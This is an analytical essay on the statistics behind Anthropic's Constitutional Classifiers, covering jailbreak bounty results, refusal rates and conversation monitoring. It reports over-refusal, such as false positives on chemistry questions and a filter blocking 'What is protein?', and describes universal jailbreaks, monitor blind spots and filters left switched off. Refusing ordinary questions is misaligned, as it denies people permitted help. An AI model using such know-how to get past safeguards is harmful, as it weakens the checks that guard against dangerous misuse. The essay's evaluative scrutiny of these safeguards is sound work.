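The classifiers raised the refusal rate on the 5,000 Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. If they refused 19 conversations that the model would have answered and changed nothing else, the exact 95% confidence interval for the increase is 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points. The increase would also be highly statistically significant, because McNemar's test would compare 19 changes in one direction with none in the other.

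Anthropic's announcement, however, calls the rise not statistically significant. This may be because the analysis treated the guarded and unguarded results as separate samples, in which case a rise of 0.38 points is not significant if the unguarded model refuses more than about 0.8% of conversations. Or the model may have written new answers for each test, so that some conversations changed from refused to answered. If, for example, 60 conversations changed from answered to refused and 41 changed the other way, the net rise would still be 19, but the p-value would be about 0.07 and the interval would run from about zero to 0.77 points. The announcement and the paper's main results give only the net change, so a reader cannot tell which interval is right.

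Sharma and colleagues took 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from WildChat. The model itself refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. Since the blocked conversations are all new refusals, the simple interval applies, and it runs from 2.4% to 4.7%. On the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the false-positive rate was 26%. So although refusals rose by 0.38 points averaged over all traffic, they may have risen much more for chemists.

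### Counting attackers instead of attempts

Before building this version, Anthropic paid people to attack a prototype and look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a subject. About 183 active participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours on this. None of them got answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

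If these 183 people were a random sample of possible attackers, the fact that none succeeded would put an upper limit of 1.6% on the share of attackers who succeed. The prototype also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, so this result is little evidence of how well a classifier would work at a threshold that a developer could use in a product.

A public demonstration in February 2025 used a more practical version of the classifiers. According to Anthropic, 339 people had more than 300,000 chats with the system over a week. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants then did, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. In the earlier automated tests, no single transformation of the prompts had elicited answers to all ten questions.

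Four successes in 300,000 chats is about one in 75,000, while four in 339 people is 1.2%, with an exact confidence interval of 0.3% to 3.0%. The rate per person is more useful to a developer assessing the risk from determined attackers. The total number of people is uncertain, though, because Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first question, so the count may leave out those who failed it.

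Sharma and colleagues also used the prototype's results to estimate how much the classifiers would hinder a project with 50 steps. They assumed that an attacker always gets detailed answers without classifiers, but with them gets a detailed answer 60% of the time and a partial answer otherwise. They put the chance of completing a step at 95% with a detailed answer and 50% with a partial one. If the steps are independent, the classifiers reduce the chance of completing all 50 from 7.7% to about 0.0002%, a factor of roughly 36,000. The paper's simulation gives a median reduction factor of 100,000. The calculation depends heavily on the 50% figure, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people can probably recover from some errors by asking again. If that raised the chance of completing a step after a partial answer to 90%, the classifiers would reduce the overall chance only about threefold.

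### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems in January 2026. The first, the "last generation", is their implementation of the 2025 design. The second replaces that design's two classifiers with one "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. The third runs a classifier that uses less compute before the exchange classifier. The fourth, the production system, uses a linear probe as the first stage. When the probe escalates a conversation, the system combines the probe's score with that of a fine-tuned classifier.

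The developers chose some parts of the production system using a fixed test set of about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks had never gone into classifier training. But they then chose the probe's weight in the combined score by minimising the attack success rate on this same set. Equal weights did almost as well, so the bias from choosing the weight is probably small. They also compared loss functions, numbers of layers and amounts of smoothing on the same kind of data, so the attack success rate of about 1.4% against the best probe is partly a result of choosing among the options tested.

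Human attackers then provided fresh data. The table gives the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that get answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The intervals are exact 95% Poisson limits calculated from the published counts.

| System | Relative computing cost | Refused share of production traffic | Vulnerabilities / queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries (interval) |
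|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.019 (0.010–0.032) |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.009 (0.001–0.032) |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.009 (0.003–0.021) |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.005 (0.0001–0.028) |

The reduction in compute is large, but the evidence for greater robustness is much weaker because the estimates rest on so few vulnerabilities. The production system's vulnerability rate is almost three-quarters lower than the last generation's, but the two-sided p-value is about 0.30. At the last generation's rate, the production system's 198,000 queries would produce only 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is not unusual.

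#### What a rate per query means

Even these wide intervals are too narrow, because they treat each query as an independent attempt. Red-teamers write each query after seeing the results of earlier ones, and may need thousands to develop one attack. The production system received its 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours of work, an average of one every 32 seconds, so many were probably automated or small variations on earlier ones. If someone sends twice as many variations before succeeding, the measured rate halves even though the classifier is no safer.

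The number of attackers would be a better basis for the statistics, but the paper does not report it. Suppose 20 attackers sent all 198,000 queries and one of them found the vulnerability. The exact confidence interval for the share of such attackers who succeed would then be 0.1% to 25%.

The number of hours has a similar problem. Testers had one success in 1,736 hours, but the person who found it reported spending 30 hours on it. The other hours mostly reflect how long less successful people tried. Cunningham and colleagues describe 30 hours as the highest minimum discovery time of the four systems. But with only one discovery, the minimum is also the average, while a system with 13 discoveries will tend to have a lower minimum even if attacks on it are equally hard to find. The researchers acknowledge that such measures depend more strongly on the amount of testing, so they use the rate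 per query as their main measure.

The query count also excludes queries from anyone who had 5% or fewer of their queries refused. This is meant to filter out people who used their free access for ordinary work, whose harmless queries would make the vulnerability rate look too low. But the classifier being tested then helps determine whose queries count. Suppose two systems each receive 300,000 queries and have two vulnerabilities. If 200,000 queries come from people above the 5% threshold on the stricter system, but only 100,000 do on the other, the stricter system's published rate will be half as high. The rule could also exclude a skilled attacker who is rarely refused. The paper does not report how often this happened or the rates without the exclusion.

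Before testing the two-stage cascade, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the largest reward to $35,000, and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. The last two changes should have helped attackers and may have made the newer systems look worse than they were. However, the count for the cascade excludes universal jailbreaks that experts outside the bounty programme found with substantial effort and automated tools.

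#### What the refusal rates mean

The refusal rates come from much more data than the vulnerability rates, but it is unclear what period they cover. According to an appendix, they cover the first week after deployment, but for the production system, the main text describes a shadow deployment, a trial on live traffic, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026.

Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries. The paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system refused, including any harmful ones. The 0.05% is therefore an upper limit on the share of traffic refused by mistake, and the false-positive rate is unknown unless people label the refused queries.

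Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals measured on 5,000 conversations in 2025 with the chemical-weapons classifiers, which guarded a different model and used a different constitution. The production system refuses about 32% less often than the last-generation system in the table, but more often than either of the two intermediate systems.

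### Later selection and monitoring

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says it generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before deploying a significant change to its classifiers. This lets attackers adapt to the new classifier before it is in use, which a fixed test set does not allow. The wider bounty programme had averaged more than 100 participants a month since May 2025. It used eight biological questions and offered up to $45,000 per universal jailbreak.

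The report's account of the bounties does not include how many vulnerabilities a new classifier may have and still pass, or how many versions failed before one was deployed. Both numbers affect the chance of deploying a classifier that is too weak. If five versions were too weak and each independently had a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 67%. Parts of the report are redacted for public safety, and publishing more about the tests could help attackers.

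The same report says that Anthropic had given less priority to offline monitoring, which looks for jailbreaks in past conversations, because it had not led to enough useful action. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a new form of monitoring, begun in June 2026, in which Claude assesses each conversation after answering, without blocking anything. On Claude Fable 5, the monitoring caught 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

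These percentages measure agreement with the more compute-intensive classifier, so they don't reflect harmful conversations that both systems miss. The 1% rate is also high for continuous monitoring. If the more compute-intensive classifier flagged one conversation in 1,000 and were always correct, only about 7% of the new system's flags would be correct.

Results for other classifiers are harder to interpret. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built one for questions about nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that in a test on synthetic prompts, it caught 94.8% of harmful queries and had no false positives. Zero false positives means little if the test had few benign prompts, and real questions may differ from synthetic ones. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve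 ever seen* reports that when Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the question "What is protein?" triggered its filters. One case cannot establish a false-positive rate, and the model soon answered the question normally.

A classifier's error rate also applies only while the classifier is switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the logging of flagged conversations. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 review the human side of these chats, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams. Testing the classifier on held-out examples could not have revealed the problem, because the fault was in the system around the classifier.

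Like Anthropic, OpenAI uses two stages, but Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's first stage detects dangerous topics, whereas Anthropic's detects jailbreak attempts. A first stage that detects topics needs a separate test, because any harmful conversations it misses never reach the second stage. The Google DeepMind study of Gemini probes gives more detail about selection than Anthropic's papers do.
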